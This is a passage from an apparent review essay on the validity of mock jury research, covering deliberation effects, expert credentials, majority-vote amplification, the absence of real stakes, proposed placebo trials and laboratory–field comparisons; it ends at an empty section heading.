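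Deliberation might also change which characteristics predict a verdict. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* describes 13 mock juries with 156 members in total. Before deliberation, men and people who believed more myths about rape were more likely to vote not guilty. Afterwards, belief in the myths still predicted these votes, but being male was no longer a significant predictor. With only 13 juries, this change could easily be chance. If it is not, researchers who collected only individual verdicts would have found both influences, even though only one lasts through deliberation.

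### Six jurors and two unequal experts

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from Salerno and colleagues, who tested whether deliberation helps jurors recognize the better science. They measured need for cognition in 1,887 students, then recruited 192 from the top and bottom thirds and formed 32 juries, each with three high scorers and three low scorers.

The juries listened to a recording adapted from Cooper, Bennett and Sukel's PCB trial. The plaintiff's expert described a study that linked PCBs to cancer in rats, while the defence expert described one that found no link. One study was strong, with a control group, a realistic method of exposing the rats to PCBs, and peer-reviewed publication. The other had none of these. The stronger study supported the plaintiff for half of the participants and the defence for the other half. The experts had similar credentials, fees and records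 of testifying. The researchers called a verdict accurate if it agreed with the stronger study.

Every jury heard both experts cross-examined on the peripheral matters of their credentials, fees and previous testimony. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. The students then gave individual verdicts, deliberated for up to 30 minutes and answered again. Combining each verdict with the student's confidence in it gave a score from 1 (complete confidence in the inaccurate verdict) to 22 (complete confidence in the accurate one).

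| Average rating | Flaws exposed, before deliberation | Flaws exposed, after deliberation | Peripheral points only, before deliberation | Peripheral points only, after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy (1 to 22) | 16.28 | 17.51 | 15.27 | 16.52 |
| Credibility of the stronger expert (1 to 6) | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Credibility of the weaker expert (1 to 6) | 4.45 | 3.52 | 4.88 | 4.36 |

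Salerno and colleagues conclude that deliberation made students more accurate only if they had heard about the flaws. In their statistical model, these students' accuracy rose by 2.17 points, regardless of their need for cognition. Among students who had heard only peripheral points, accuracy fell by 3.77 points for those low in need for cognition, though this drop was just short of statistical significance (p = .058). Accuracy did not change significantly for those high in need for cognition.

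The averages in the table give weaker support to this conclusion. Accuracy rose by 1.23 points among students who had heard about the flaws and by 1.25 among those who had not. A model's results can differ from simple averages because it adjusts for other features of the design, but these averages don't clearly show that deliberation helped only one group.

The expert ratings show a clearer difference. Students who had heard about the flaws rated the stronger expert only 0.07 points above the weaker one before deliberation, but 1.55 points above him afterwards. Students who had heard only peripheral points rated the stronger expert 0.24 points below the weaker one before deliberation and 0.40 points above him afterwards. Exposing the flaws therefore improved the stronger expert's relative standing by about 0.3 points before deliberation and 1.15 afterwards.

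A researcher who had stopped before deliberation might have concluded that this cross-examination hardly affected how jurors saw the experts. Salerno and colleagues think this could be why some earlier studies without deliberation found cross-examination ineffective. But no group in their experiment spent the half hour thinking alone, so some of the change may have come from further reflection rather than discussion.

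### What the juries talked about

The researchers transcribed the deliberations and counted 1,642 comments about the experts. About 80% concerned the substance of the testimony, while 14% relied on peripheral information and 3% explicitly rejected it. These students did more than compare the experts' credentials, though real jurors may behave differently.

Jurors were more willing to challenge some cues than others. They relied on an expert's payment in 31 comments and rejected it as a reason in 27; one juror pointed out that both experts had been paid. They relied on credentials in 71 comments and rejected them in only three. They relied 66 times on the experts' history of testifying and rejected it nine times. Discussion may therefore weaken the hired-gun effect more than the effect of credentials. But the researchers did not vary either cue between juries, so the counts don't measure how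 much influence these arguments had.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About six ran out of time, so roughly 13 must have agreed on the verdict that matched the weaker study. This is surprising, because in individual ratings the average student clearly favoured the stronger expert both before and after deliberation.

The link between peripheral comments and accurate verdicts is only just significant (p = .048), and the published 95% confidence interval includes zero (no relationship). In further analysis, the pattern appeared among jurors who already favoured the stronger expert, on juries that had heard about the flaws. Those jurors also seemed more persuasive to the others when they made more peripheral comments.

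Salerno and colleagues suggest that these jurors won over people whom the science alone had not convinced. If so, peripheral information would be useful in a group even when it doesn't indicate which expert is right. But jurors were not assigned to make such comments, so those who had already won the argument about the science might have had more time to mention credentials. The analysis also depends on only 16 juries. In the other 16, peripheral comments had no significant relationship with accuracy.

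### When discussion helps

An earlier experiment by Salerno and McCauley had different results for jurors who dislike effortful thinking. According to a summary from the Fahs-Beck Fund (2021), *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts*, 55 students listened to a civil trial with one high-quality expert and one low-quality expert. Half heard both experts cross-examined, and the rest heard no cross-examination. The students rated the defendant's culpability before and after deliberating.

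After deliberation, the students' ratings moved towards the position of the better expert. The change was larger among students low in need for cognition, and this difference was larger without cross-examination. Discussion apparently helped students who had gained less from the testimony on their own. In the later experiment, however, similar students became slightly less accurate after deliberation when cross-examination had covered only peripheral points.

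Cross-examination may account for the difference between these results. Without it, students who had followed the science could explain it to the others, while questions about fees and credentials may have given the group something less useful to discuss. But 55 students would fill only nine six-person juries, so the difference may also be due to chance.

Discussion can even introduce a bias. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Blake McKimmie and others in which an expert's gender affected mock jurors only after they had deliberated. They point out that the studies in this line of research either allowed five minutes of discussion or used a scripted exchange on a computer. A longer discussion might have corrected the bias or spread it to more jurors.

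Discussion therefore seems most likely to reduce reliance on peripheral cues when at least some jurors understand the substance of the testimony and can explain it. It may not help when nobody has noticed the flaw in the testimony, or when everyone finds the same cue convincing. This is partly a guess, because neither Salerno experiment compared the effect of an expert's credentials or fee before and after deliberation.

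### How a group can enlarge a bias

A group can also change the size of a bias without discussion, because a simple majority vote is enough to amplify it. Salerno and colleagues cite a 1996 article by Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer for the point that groups can reproduce, amplify or weaken the processes found in individuals.

Suppose that an impressive credential raises each juror's chance of siding with an expert from 50% to 60%. Each of 12 jurors votes independently, the majority decides, and a coin toss settles a tie. If p is each juror's chance of siding with the expert, the group's chance is

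P(at least 7 of 12 votes) + ½ × P(exactly 6 of 12 votes)

When each juror's chance, p, is 50%, the group's chance is also 50%. When p is 60%, there is a 66.5% chance of at least seven votes and a 17.7% chance of exactly six. Counting half of the six-vote ties, the group's chance is 66.5% + 8.8%, or about 75%. The credential therefore adds 10 percentage points to each juror's chance and about 25 to the group's.

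For a panel of three, the chance is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At 60%, this is 21.6% + 43.2%, or about 65%, an increase of 15 points from 50%. The same arithmetic applies to pooling the labels of three annotators who never speak to each other.

Voting enlarges the credential's effect because jurors' individual quirks tend to cancel out, while the credential pushes all of them in the same direction. Voting also enlarges the effect of anything else that shifts all the jurors slightly, including a good argument.

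The size of the increase depends on how close the case is:

| Each juror's chance of siding with the expert | Panel of three | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 30% | From 10% to 22% | From 1% to 8% |
| From 50% to 60% | From 50% to 65% | From 50% to 75% |
| From 80% to 90% | From 90% to 97% | From 99% to almost 100% |

In a one-sided case, a jury of 12 reduces the effect of the expert's credential, because most jurors would have voted the same way without it. The increase from 50% to 75% therefore applies to close cases, not to trials in general.

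### What real discussion changes

Across a set of trials, the votes of jurors on the same jury are correlated because they hear the same evidence. Suppose the expert's side is weak in half of all trials, where each juror has a 20% chance of agreeing with it, and strong in the other half, where each has an 80% chance. The credential raises both chances by 10 percentage points. The average chance that an individual juror agrees still rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of 12-person juries that agree rises only from 50% to about 54%. If a study reports only the average effect on individual jurors, readers cannot distinguish this situation from the example in which every case is close.

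The two sides may also differ in how easily they can turn a majority into a verdict. In the Scottish Government study, only one of the six juries with an initial majority for guilty went on to convict. If the same proportion held in a close criminal case where the expert testifies for the prosecution and the jury must be unanimous, and no other jury convicted, the credential would raise the conviction rate from about 6% to 11%, instead of from 50% to 75%. Six juries are far too few to establish that proportion, but the example shows how much the decision rule could matter.

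Some jurors also influence deliberation more than others. In the 2004 study by Shestowsky and Horowitz, mock jurors high in need for cognition talked more, and the other jurors found them more persuasive. If these jurors rely less on credentials, as the two-route theory predicts, their influence should weaken the effect of credentials on the group. A confident juror who trusts credentials could strengthen that effect.

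Finally, the calculation assumes that the credential affects each juror as much after discussion as before. Discussion may weaken the effect if someone points out that the credential is irrelevant, or strengthen it if someone reminds jurors who had forgotten it. But even if discussion halved the effect, so that each juror had a 55% chance of siding with the expert, a majority vote of 12 would still do so about 63% of the time. In a close case, deliberation could therefore make individual jurors less biased and still leave the verdict more sensitive to the credential than a study of individuals would suggest.

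### Reading studies of individual verdicts

A study without deliberation can show how a feature of an expert affects people who have not discussed the case. This is useful evidence about juries because initial majorities strongly influence verdicts. If a credential makes jurors more likely to favour one side before deliberation, it will probably make juries somewhat more likely to favour that side too, unless discussion reverses the effect.

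The size of the effect is much less certain. Blinded experts roughly doubled the odds that a juror would favor one side. In a close case, that would raise a juror's chance of supporting that side from 50% to about 67%, and the majority calculation would give a group of 12 about an 88% chance of doing so. In a one-sided case, blinding might change hardly any jury verdicts. A court should not treat the result for individuals as a forecast of jury verdicts in either kind of case.

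Null results have a similar problem. In a close case, a majority vote could enlarge an effect that a small study of individuals had missed, and the ratings of the PCB experts suggest that some effects may become clear only after jurors have talked. Researchers who find that cross-examination or an explanation makes no difference to individuals should therefore be especially cautious about saying that it would make no difference to a jury.

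Fraser and colleagues reasonably object to including deliberation because it can introduce confounding factors, such as jurors' personalities. One forceful juror can change a group's verdict, so a study needs enough juries for such differences to average out.

### Testing discussion directly

A better experiment would use a close civil case with opposing experts and randomly vary one expert's credentials and the quality of that expert's argument. Some participants would deliberate in juries and others would spend the same time reconsidering the case alone, which would separate the effect of discussion from the effect of more thought. Only a random half would give a verdict beforehand, because stating an opinion may make people reluctant to change it.

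The researchers could then group the verdicts of the people who had worked alone into artificial juries and decide each case by majority vote. If real juries responded to credentials as the artificial ones did, discussion would have added little beyond counting votes. If they responded less to credentials and more to the quality of the argument, discussion would have helped. The researchers should repeat the experiment with one-sided cases and with juries that must be unanimous, because the effect of voting depends on how one-sided the case is and how many jurors must agree.

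Researchers would need about 58 juries for each version of the expert, or nearly 1,400 people in groups of 12, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 75% in jury verdicts. To show that discussion had reduced the increase from 25 points to 13, they would need about 520 juries in total, or more than 6,000 people, even if they knew exactly what the majority rule predicted. The Scottish project, the largest mock jury study in the United Kingdom at the time, had 64 juries.

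Six-person juries that meet by video would reduce the cost of including deliberation in experiments. Researchers could also reanalyze individual and group verdicts from existing mock jury studies. Recordings of real civil juries could show whether jurors use arguments similar to those of mock jurors.

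## Decisions without real consequences

Researchers can make mock jury experiments more realistic by recruiting older participants, filming a full trial and letting people deliberate, but the participants usually know that their verdict will not affect anyone. The Supreme Court raised this objection in *Lockhart v. McCree*. Bornstein and McCabe regard the lack of consequences as the one limitation that better methods cannot remove, because it is what makes a study a simulation.

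Bornstein and McCabe also say that most mock jurors take the task seriously and that their deliberations can become heated. Some researchers look for such involvement in what jurors say. Goodman-Delahunty, Rossner and Tait, in *Simulation and dissimulation in jury research*, examined realism in the deliberations of 12 juries that had watched actors perform a trial live. But a mock juror who is absorbed in the task, as people become absorbed in films, might still respond to an expert differently if the verdict counted.

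### Three kinds of stakes

"Stakes" can mean three different things:

- Consequences for the parties. The verdict sends someone to prison, or makes one side pay the other.
- Accountability. The decision-maker expects to justify the decision to someone.
- Reward for being right. The decision-maker gains or loses something depending on whether the answer is correct.

Real jurors' verdicts have consequences for the parties, and jurors are partly accountable for them. They sit in front of the parties, although MacCoun notes that they are partly anonymous and don't formally have to explain their verdict. They earn nothing extra for a correct verdict, and usually nobody can tell them whether they reached one. Participants in most simulations face no such consequences or accountability, and they receive their payment or course credit whatever they decide.

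Real consequences might make jurors work harder, but more pressure does not always make people think more carefully. MacCoun describes Irving Janis and Leon Mann's 1977 theory that people weigh their options carefully only under moderate stress and with enough time. With too little time they panic, and when every option looks bad they make excuses for the outcome they expect. MacCoun doubts that the theory distinguishes real jurors from mock jurors, because trials move slowly and neither group can choose a verdict that is certain to be right.

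Consequences raise the standard of proof only if they make a wrongful conviction seem worse relative to a wrongful acquittal. A reward for correct verdicts could lower it. If a mock juror gains 50 cents for a correct verdict and loses 50 cents for an incorrect one, both mistakes are equally bad for the juror, so C and A are equal in the formula for the conviction threshold, C / (C + A), and the threshold is 50%. Paying mock jurors this way would give them a reason to convict whenever guilt was more likely than not, even though the judge had told them to require much stronger proof.

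The effect of real stakes on jurors' reliance on experts is harder to predict. According to the two-route theory, motivated listeners pay more attention to arguments and less to credentials, but only if they can follow the arguments. Jurors who badly want to be right but cannot follow biochemical testimony may depend even more on the expert's credentials. Accountability could have a similar effect, because trusting the more distinguished professor is easy to defend. Real stakes might therefore weaken the influence of credentials in a simple case and strengthen it in a technical one.

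### Comparing real and hypothetical verdicts

Bornstein and McCabe found only five studies that directly tested whether consequences for the parties affect jurors' decisions. The first, by Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel (1974), used ten criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. Diamond and Zeisel were studying peremptory challenges, which let lawyers remove prospective jurors without giving a reason. Three juries sat through each trial: the real jury, a random sample of the jury pool, and a jury of people the lawyers had removed. The two experimental juries received the usual fee and deliberated in separate rooms, but they knew that their verdicts would not affect the defendant.

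The other four studies used cases of student discipline, because students might believe that a university wanted their verdict. David Wilson and Edward Donnerstein (1977) used the case of a student accused of stealing an exam and distributing the questions. They told some participants that the hearing was real and others that it was an experiment. Martin Kaplan and Sharon Krupa (1986) asked students to judge someone accused of cheating on an exam that they had all taken themselves. David Suggs and John Berman (1979) told one group that a department head wanted students' opinions on a plagiarism case and would consider them carefully, but did not promise that those opinions would decide the outcome.

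Norbert Kerr and colleagues (1979) did the most to make their story believable. They told participants that the university was testing a new disciplinary method, and that a case of property damage had come from a nearby campus because of publicity there. An assistant posing as a participant said she had read about the case in the campus newspaper, and the researchers excused her. Another assistant, in a coat and tie, played the co-chairman of the disciplinary committee. Participants read a transcript and deliberated for up to 45 minutes. The other three student studies included no deliberation.

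| Study | Decisions when the consequences were real or participants were told they were | Evidence that participants believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Zeisel | Real juries tended to convict less often | No deception; jurors knew whether their verdict counted |
| Wilson and Donnerstein | More guilty verdicts, and better memory for the evidence | None reported |
| Kerr and colleagues | No significant difference in verdicts, sentences or deliberation time | 7 of 108 expressed suspicion or misunderstanding |
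| Suggs and Berman | No overall difference in penalties | 30% had no doubt that the case was real |
| Kaplan and Krupa | More guilty verdicts, but only when the evidence was weak and participants controlled the punishment | Researchers removed three participants who had seen through the story |

Bornstein and McCabe conclude that the five studies provide no consensus about how consequences affect jurors' decisions. MacCoun noted in 2005 that no study had examined the question since 1986.

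Kaplan and Krupa thought the seriousness of the case might explain the conflict between the first two studies, because a federal conviction does far more harm than a penalty for stealing an exam. They also suggested that their own participants had a personal interest in the outcome. Students who have taken an exam honestly may resent someone who cheated on it, and a court would try to keep people with such an interest off a jury.

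Diamond and Zeisel's study is the only one of the five with real defendants, but its juries differed in how they were selected as well as in whether their verdicts counted. The lawyers had removed people from the real juries, while one experimental jury consisted entirely of the people they removed and the other had not gone through selection at all. The juries might have reached different verdicts even if all their verdicts had been binding. The study also covered only ten trials. If a researcher compares the real jury with one experimental jury in each trial, the difference can be statistically significant only if the experimental jury is harsher in at least six.

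### Doubts about the cover story

The student studies depend on whether the participants believed what the researchers told them. Wilson and Donnerstein's participants were earning extra credit in a psychology course, so many may have suspected they were in an experiment. Kaplan and Krupa asked their participants for comments, concerns or feelings about the procedure. Bornstein and McCabe point out that such a general question could miss people who had doubts but did not mention them.

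Suggs and Berman asked participants whether they believed the case was real. Of those who had heard that it was, 30% had no doubt, 53% had some doubt, 15% had strong doubt and 1% were sure it was not real. Sixty-four percent doubted that their opinions would affect the decision.

Participants' doubts about whether the consequences are real can hide a large effect. If real consequences changed the conviction rate by 20 percentage points, but only among the 30% of participants who fully believed in them, the average change would be 6 points. Researchers would need about 11 times as many participants to detect 6 points as to detect 20. Participants with slight doubts probably respond to some extent, so the average change may be larger, but a null result is still weak evidence that real consequences have no effect.

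Kerr and colleagues provide the best evidence that participants believed the case was real. The seven who expressed suspicion or misunderstanding said they had treated it as real because it might have been. Participants told that the case was real also rated their decision as more important for the defendant than the mock jurors did. This study's null result is therefore the most informative among the student studies, though it could have missed a fairly large difference. With 108 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in individual verdicts only if the difference was about 19 percentage points or more.

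The 45-minute limit may also have hidden a difference between the groups. Bornstein and McCabe cite the suggestion that, with unlimited time, dissenters on a mock jury might give in more readily than dissenters who think the verdict is real.

Because it is difficult to convince people that a case is real, researchers have also varied the size of an imaginary penalty. In a 1972 study by Neil Vidmar, mock jurors acquitted most often when their only other option was a conviction for first-degree murder. But some may have thought the defendant guilty of a lesser crime that they were not allowed to choose. Jonathan Freedman and colleagues later made the evidence equally sufficient for each charge, and found no sign that severe penalties reduced convictions.

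Kaplan objected that the important factor is whether jurors believe the consequences are real. Bornstein and McCabe similarly doubt that going from no penalty to any penalty is like going from six months in prison to twelve. If they are right, comparing two imaginary sentences reveals little about what happens when the sentence becomes real.

### Consequences and the influence of testimony

None of the five studies varied an expert's credentials, fee or argument, though three varied something at least related. The studies mostly show whether consequences change how often people convict, but research on expert persuasion depends on whether consequences change how much a feature of the expert matters.

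Wilson and Donnerstein varied the defendant's character and physical attractiveness. Attractiveness is a peripheral cue, so the two-route theory predicts that it should matter less to people who think the case is real. Bornstein and McCabe list no interaction between consequences and the other variables in this study. That is mildly reassuring, but Wilson and Donnerstein did not establish that their participants believed the case was real.

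Suggs and Berman varied whether participants heard mitigating testimony, which made the plagiarism seem less blameworthy. They also varied how credible the testimony was and whether it came from the defendant or someone else. Participants who had been told the case was real chose milder penalties after hearing mitigating testimony, whoever gave it. Among those who knew the case was hypothetical, none of these variables reliably affected the penalty. If the result holds more generally, simulations can miss effects that testimony would have in real cases, whereas the usual worry is that they exaggerate such effects. But neither the defendant nor the other witness was an expert, and the result needs replicating.

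Kaplan and Krupa varied the strength of the evidence. Students who controlled the punishment convicted more often on weak evidence when they believed the case was real. This suggests that the strength of the evidence mattered less to people who thought the verdict counted. Yet Bornstein and McCabe write that the effect of evidence did not interact with anything else, which is hard to reconcile with the result they describe. The results of the three studies are therefore inconsistent even for ordinary evidence.

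In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper varied whether jurors in a simulated price-fixing case knew that the court would triple any damages they awarded. They also varied whether the expert used a statistical model or a more concrete comparison. Both the award and its tripling were hypothetical, so the experiment tested how jurors use information about consequences, not whether real consequences affect them.

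Research on framing, the effect of describing the same options differently, offers a better test of how real stakes interact with a bias. In the classic task, a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, most prefer the gamble.

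Anton Kühberger and colleagues compared framing effects with real and hypothetical payoffs, both small and large. Framing affected choices when the payoffs were large but not when they were small. It made no difference whether the payoffs were real, so for this bias hypothetical decisions were a good substitute for real ones. However, the same people made both kinds of decision, and some may have tried to be consistent. Bornstein and McCabe also point out that a juror's decision mainly affects someone else, unlike a choice between gambles, which mainly affects the person choosing.

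### Paying people to be right

Rewards are easier to test because the researcher only has to pay. MacCoun credits Bornstein and McCabe with noting that even very large rewards have had no consistent effect on the quality of decisions in engaging tasks. But in their footnote, Bornstein and McCabe write that incentives have "robust effects on behavior" in many areas. They also cite a review by Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann, who concluded that payment often brings decisions closer to the standards of rational choice theory but does not guarantee good ones. These claims are compatible if rewards make people try harder but extra effort helps only with some tasks.

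Research on anchoring, the tendency for a number to pull people's estimates towards it, supports this distinction. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* describes two experiments on the effects of financial incentives and warnings. The researchers argue that people adjust with some effort from numbers they think of themselves, but that a different mental process produces anchoring on numbers someone else supplies, so incentives affect the two kinds differently. When an expert tells jurors how much compensation to award, the number comes from someone else. If effort helps only with adjustment, a reward for accuracy might not do much to weaken the expert's influence.

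In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) paid participants to solve maths problems after hearing from two competing experts. The problems came from the SAT, a university admissions test, and each had two possible answers. Participants gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for an incorrect one and could leave a problem blank. For each problem, the researchers chose two participants to act as experts and showed them the answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every listener who answered incorrectly. Both could lie. The listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert gained from correct answers.

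In some conditions, the experts faced a fine for lying or a chance that the researchers would correct false statements before reading them out. In other conditions, the experts exchanged reasons for their answers. The table shows estimated earnings per problem for participants with SAT maths scores below or above the median.

| Condition | Lower scorers | Higher scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 cents | 16 cents |
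| Competing experts | 7 cents | 19 cents |
| Competing experts, $1 fine for lying | 28 cents | 32 cents |
| Competing experts, $15 fine for lying | 35 cents | 36 cents |
| Competing experts who could exchange reasons freely | 27 cents | 34 cents |

For someone who answers every problem, earning 7 cents per problem means getting 57% right, and earning 35 cents means 85%. Lower scorers therefore did little better than guessing when they heard two experts, even though their own money was at stake. They did much better when they knew the experts would be fined for lying. The fines also affected whether the experts lied, so part of the improvement may have come from better information rather than better judgment by the listeners.

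Boudreau and McCubbins found no statistically significant difference in earnings between lower and higher scorers when the experts exchanged reasons, and concluded that the exchange had closed the gap. But the estimated gap was 7 cents, the same as with no experts. The interval around it ran from −6 to 22 cents, so the gap might have disappeared or tripled. The figures do support the claim that both groups earned more when the experts gave reasons.

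Exchanging reasons helped only on easy problems, where participants earned 45 cents when experts exchanged reasons and 25 cents when they gave only their answers. On difficult problems, participants earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too hard to understand or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. Their companion paper, *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), reports that competition made experts truthful often enough to improve decisions overall.

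These results fit the two-route theory's claim that motivation is not enough without ability. They do not show whether the reward changed how much participants relied on an expert, because the experiment had no unpaid group for comparison. Participants in every group, including those without experts, could win or lose the same 50 cents. The setting also excluded most of the cues that interest jury researchers. The experts were anonymous and had no credentials, and the experimenter read their statements aloud so that listeners could not judge their voices.

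### Answering to other people

Bornstein and McCabe write that abundant research shows people reason in more rational and complex ways when they have to justify their decisions. The 1999 review they cite, by Lerner and Tetlock, supports this only for people who don't know their audience's views, since people who know those views tend to conform to them.

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment on a theory whose third possibility is that people who have already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that this makes people more extreme and more rigid. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of this research, reports that in another Tetlock study, which used a murder trial, accountability made people less likely to interpret the evidence through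 an existing theory, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment.

Jurors know from the start that they will have to discuss the case, and at first they don't know what the other jurors think. Both conditions encourage careful thought. Once the jurors have voted openly, each has a position to defend and knows the majority's view. Some may then hold their position more rigidly, while others may give way. Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's opinion and return to their own when the audience has gone. A juror who votes to acquit with the majority and later says privately that the defendant was guilty may have made such a shift.

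In a simulated meeting with professional staff from several advertising agencies, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability sometimes led participants to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most objectively accurate information. The paper contrasts this with earlier laboratory findings. An expert's prestige is often socially acceptable evidence, so jurors who expect to explain themselves might give it more weight, not less.

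Jury researchers could test whether consequences change an expert's influence without deceiving anyone about the defendant. They could tell half of the mock jurors that they will have to explain their verdict to a judge whose opinion they do not know, and vary the expert's credentials and argument in both halves. Bornstein and McCabe recommend varying accountability or rewards as a partial substitute for varying the consequences for the parties. If credentials had the same effect in both halves, that would rule out one reason to distrust simulations, but researchers would still not know how a real prison sentence would change the effect.

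### Placebo trials

In *Placebo Trials*, Stillwell proposes a more drastic experiment. A court would summon jurors in the normal way to hear a staged trial that they believed was real. Only the judge, the lawyers and the supposed defendant would know otherwise. The prosecution would always fail to prove one element of the crime, so the correct verdict would always be acquittal. Researchers would run the same trial with and without a particular feature, such as evidence about gangs, and compare the acquittal rates. The features Stillwell wants to test include preliminary instructions, the unanimity rule and a payment for reaching the correct verdict.

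A placebo trial would combine control over the evidence with sworn jurors, deliberation and the belief that the verdict has consequences. Shadow juries, which *Mock Juries, Real Trials* recommends reviving, hear real evidence but know that their verdict does not count. Researchers could also vary the credentials of an expert in the placebo trial whose testimony did not supply the missing proof. If juries convicted more often when the expert had strong credentials, those credentials would have led them into a mistake.

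Stillwell acknowledges that the experiment would be expensive. If strong credentials raised wrongful convictions from 5% to 15%, researchers would need about 280 trials in total for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Each trial would require a courtroom, a judge, lawyers and 12 jurors, none of whom had agreed to take part in an experiment. The jurors might worry about a defendant who was never in danger, and feel deceived when they learned the truth.

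If the public knew that some trials were staged, jurors in real trials might suspect that theirs was too. If those jurors became careless, real defendants would suffer. Stillwell lists knowledge of placebo trials as one of the variables to test, but a test that found no harm would apply only to the level of suspicion it created. Placebo trials also cannot detect wrongful acquittals, because acquittal is always the correct verdict in them. A jury that distrusted every prosecution expert would be right every time in a placebo trial, but might acquit guilty people in other cases.

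To show how real jurors differ from mock jurors, researchers running placebo trials would have to tell some juries that the trial was staged, because otherwise every jury would believe that its verdict counted. They would also have to vary the expert's credentials in both groups. They might find that believing in the trial changes the conviction rate but not the effect of a doctorate, in which case simulations would get only the rate wrong. The existing studies give reason to suspect that stakes can change conviction rates, but nobody can yet predict in which direction. Researchers have only indirect evidence on whether stakes change an expert's influence, mostly from studies in which students judged other students and no expert was involved.

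## Comparisons with real juries and field data

Most of the comparisons described so far are between simulations. For more than two hundred effects, psychologists have also compared laboratory results with results from workplaces, classrooms and other ordinary settings. Very few of those effects concern juries, so the comparisons mainly show how often laboratory findings in general also appear outside the laboratory.

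### Pairing laboratory and field effects

Researchers can compare laboratory and field effects using meta-analyses that report the two kinds of study separately for the same question. Each comparison gives a pair of average effects. For example, social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, averaged 0.47 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.25 in the field. With enough pairs, researchers can calculate the correlation between laboratory and field effects. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs lie on a rising straight line, and a correlation near 0 means that laboratory effects barely help predict field effects. Researchers can also count how often something that raises an outcome in the laboratory lowers it in the field.

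Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared 38 pairs of laboratory and field effect sizes from 21 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.73. They concluded that psychological laboratory research had generally produced truths rather than trivialities. But the laboratory and field results in some pairs differ widely. For example, ingratiation, such as flattery, improved people's evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies but worsened them by 0.07 in the field.

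Only one of the 38 pairs concerned trials. In that pair, authoritarian attitudes had an average effect on verdicts of 0.30 standard deviations when participants read, heard or watched a recording of a case, and 0.49 in live trials. The live-trial figure comes from just three samples, and both figures measure the effect of jurors' attitudes, not of a witness.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that their method favoured agreement. Averaging many studies removes the peculiarities of each one, and psychologists tend to produce enough studies for a meta-analysis only when a line of research is succeeding.

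Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs of lab and field effects from 82 meta-analyses. In some pairs, the "field" effect came only from a more realistic condition, such as a real group instead of one created for the experiment. The table leaves out one extreme pair. Each effect is itself a correlation, which Mitchell called small up to 0.20, medium up to 0.40, and large above that.

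| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial and organizational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

The overall correlation is almost the same as in 1999, but it depends heavily on industrial and organizational psychology (the study of people at work), without which it falls to 0.55. Including the extreme pair lowers the correlation for social psychology from 0.53 to 0.29.

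Research on expert persuasion takes its main theory and many of its methods from social psychology, so the 26% of effects that changed sign there is probably the more relevant figure. Mitchell thinks social psychology did worse partly because it studies so many small effects. In the DNA experiments, the effect of a doctorate on ratings of general expertise was also small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10 to 0.14.

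Small laboratory effects match field results less well than large ones partly for statistical reasons. An effect close to zero can change sign by chance, and sorting effects by size leaves less variation within each group, which tends to lower the correlations. Even so, the direction of a small laboratory effect is a much less reliable guide to the field than the direction of a large one. Mitchell's large effects are averages over many studies, however, while the large effect of credentials in the PCB trial comes from one experiment with 54 people and might look much smaller after ten more experiments.

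### Why a high correlation does not validate one finding

According to Mitchell, researchers had often cited the 1999 correlation to reassure readers that a new laboratory result would probably generalize. The correlation can't support that claim on its own, partly because it doesn't show whether laboratory and field effects are similar in size. Suppose five features of an expert raise the conviction rate by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percentage points among mock jurors, and by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points among real ones. The correlation between the two sets of effects is 1, but the simulations exaggerate every effect tenfold.

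In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average because differences in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.18, slightly more than the average effect of 0.17. If the differences are roughly normal and unrelated to the size of the effect, an average laboratory effect of 0.17 could correspond to a field effect anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. A reader could therefore infer the more likely direction of the field effect from the laboratory result alone, but little about its size.

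The correlation also varies by topic. It was 0.97 for studies of organizational behaviour and 0.28 for comparisons of men and women. In leadership research, it was 0.93 in meta-analyses led by social psychologists and 0.63 in those led by industrial and organizational psychologists, the reverse of the general pattern. These topics contributed few pairs, so the exact figures are unstable, but the variation is a reason not to assume that a subfield's average applies to a particular question.

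Another difficulty is deciding which laboratory and field studies address the same question. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalyzed social science experiments run in parallel in both settings. They found a correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of the lab and field effects, but warned that researchers assemble such pairs ad hoc, which may distort the result.

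These comparisons are best used as a starting estimate. One might first give a social psychology finding about a 75% chance of keeping its direction outside the laboratory, then adjust that estimate based on the details of the finding. Expert persuasion poses an extra problem because the comparisons could include only topics that had been studied in the field, and courts don't let researchers randomly assign experts to real trials.

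### Pretrial publicity as a substitute

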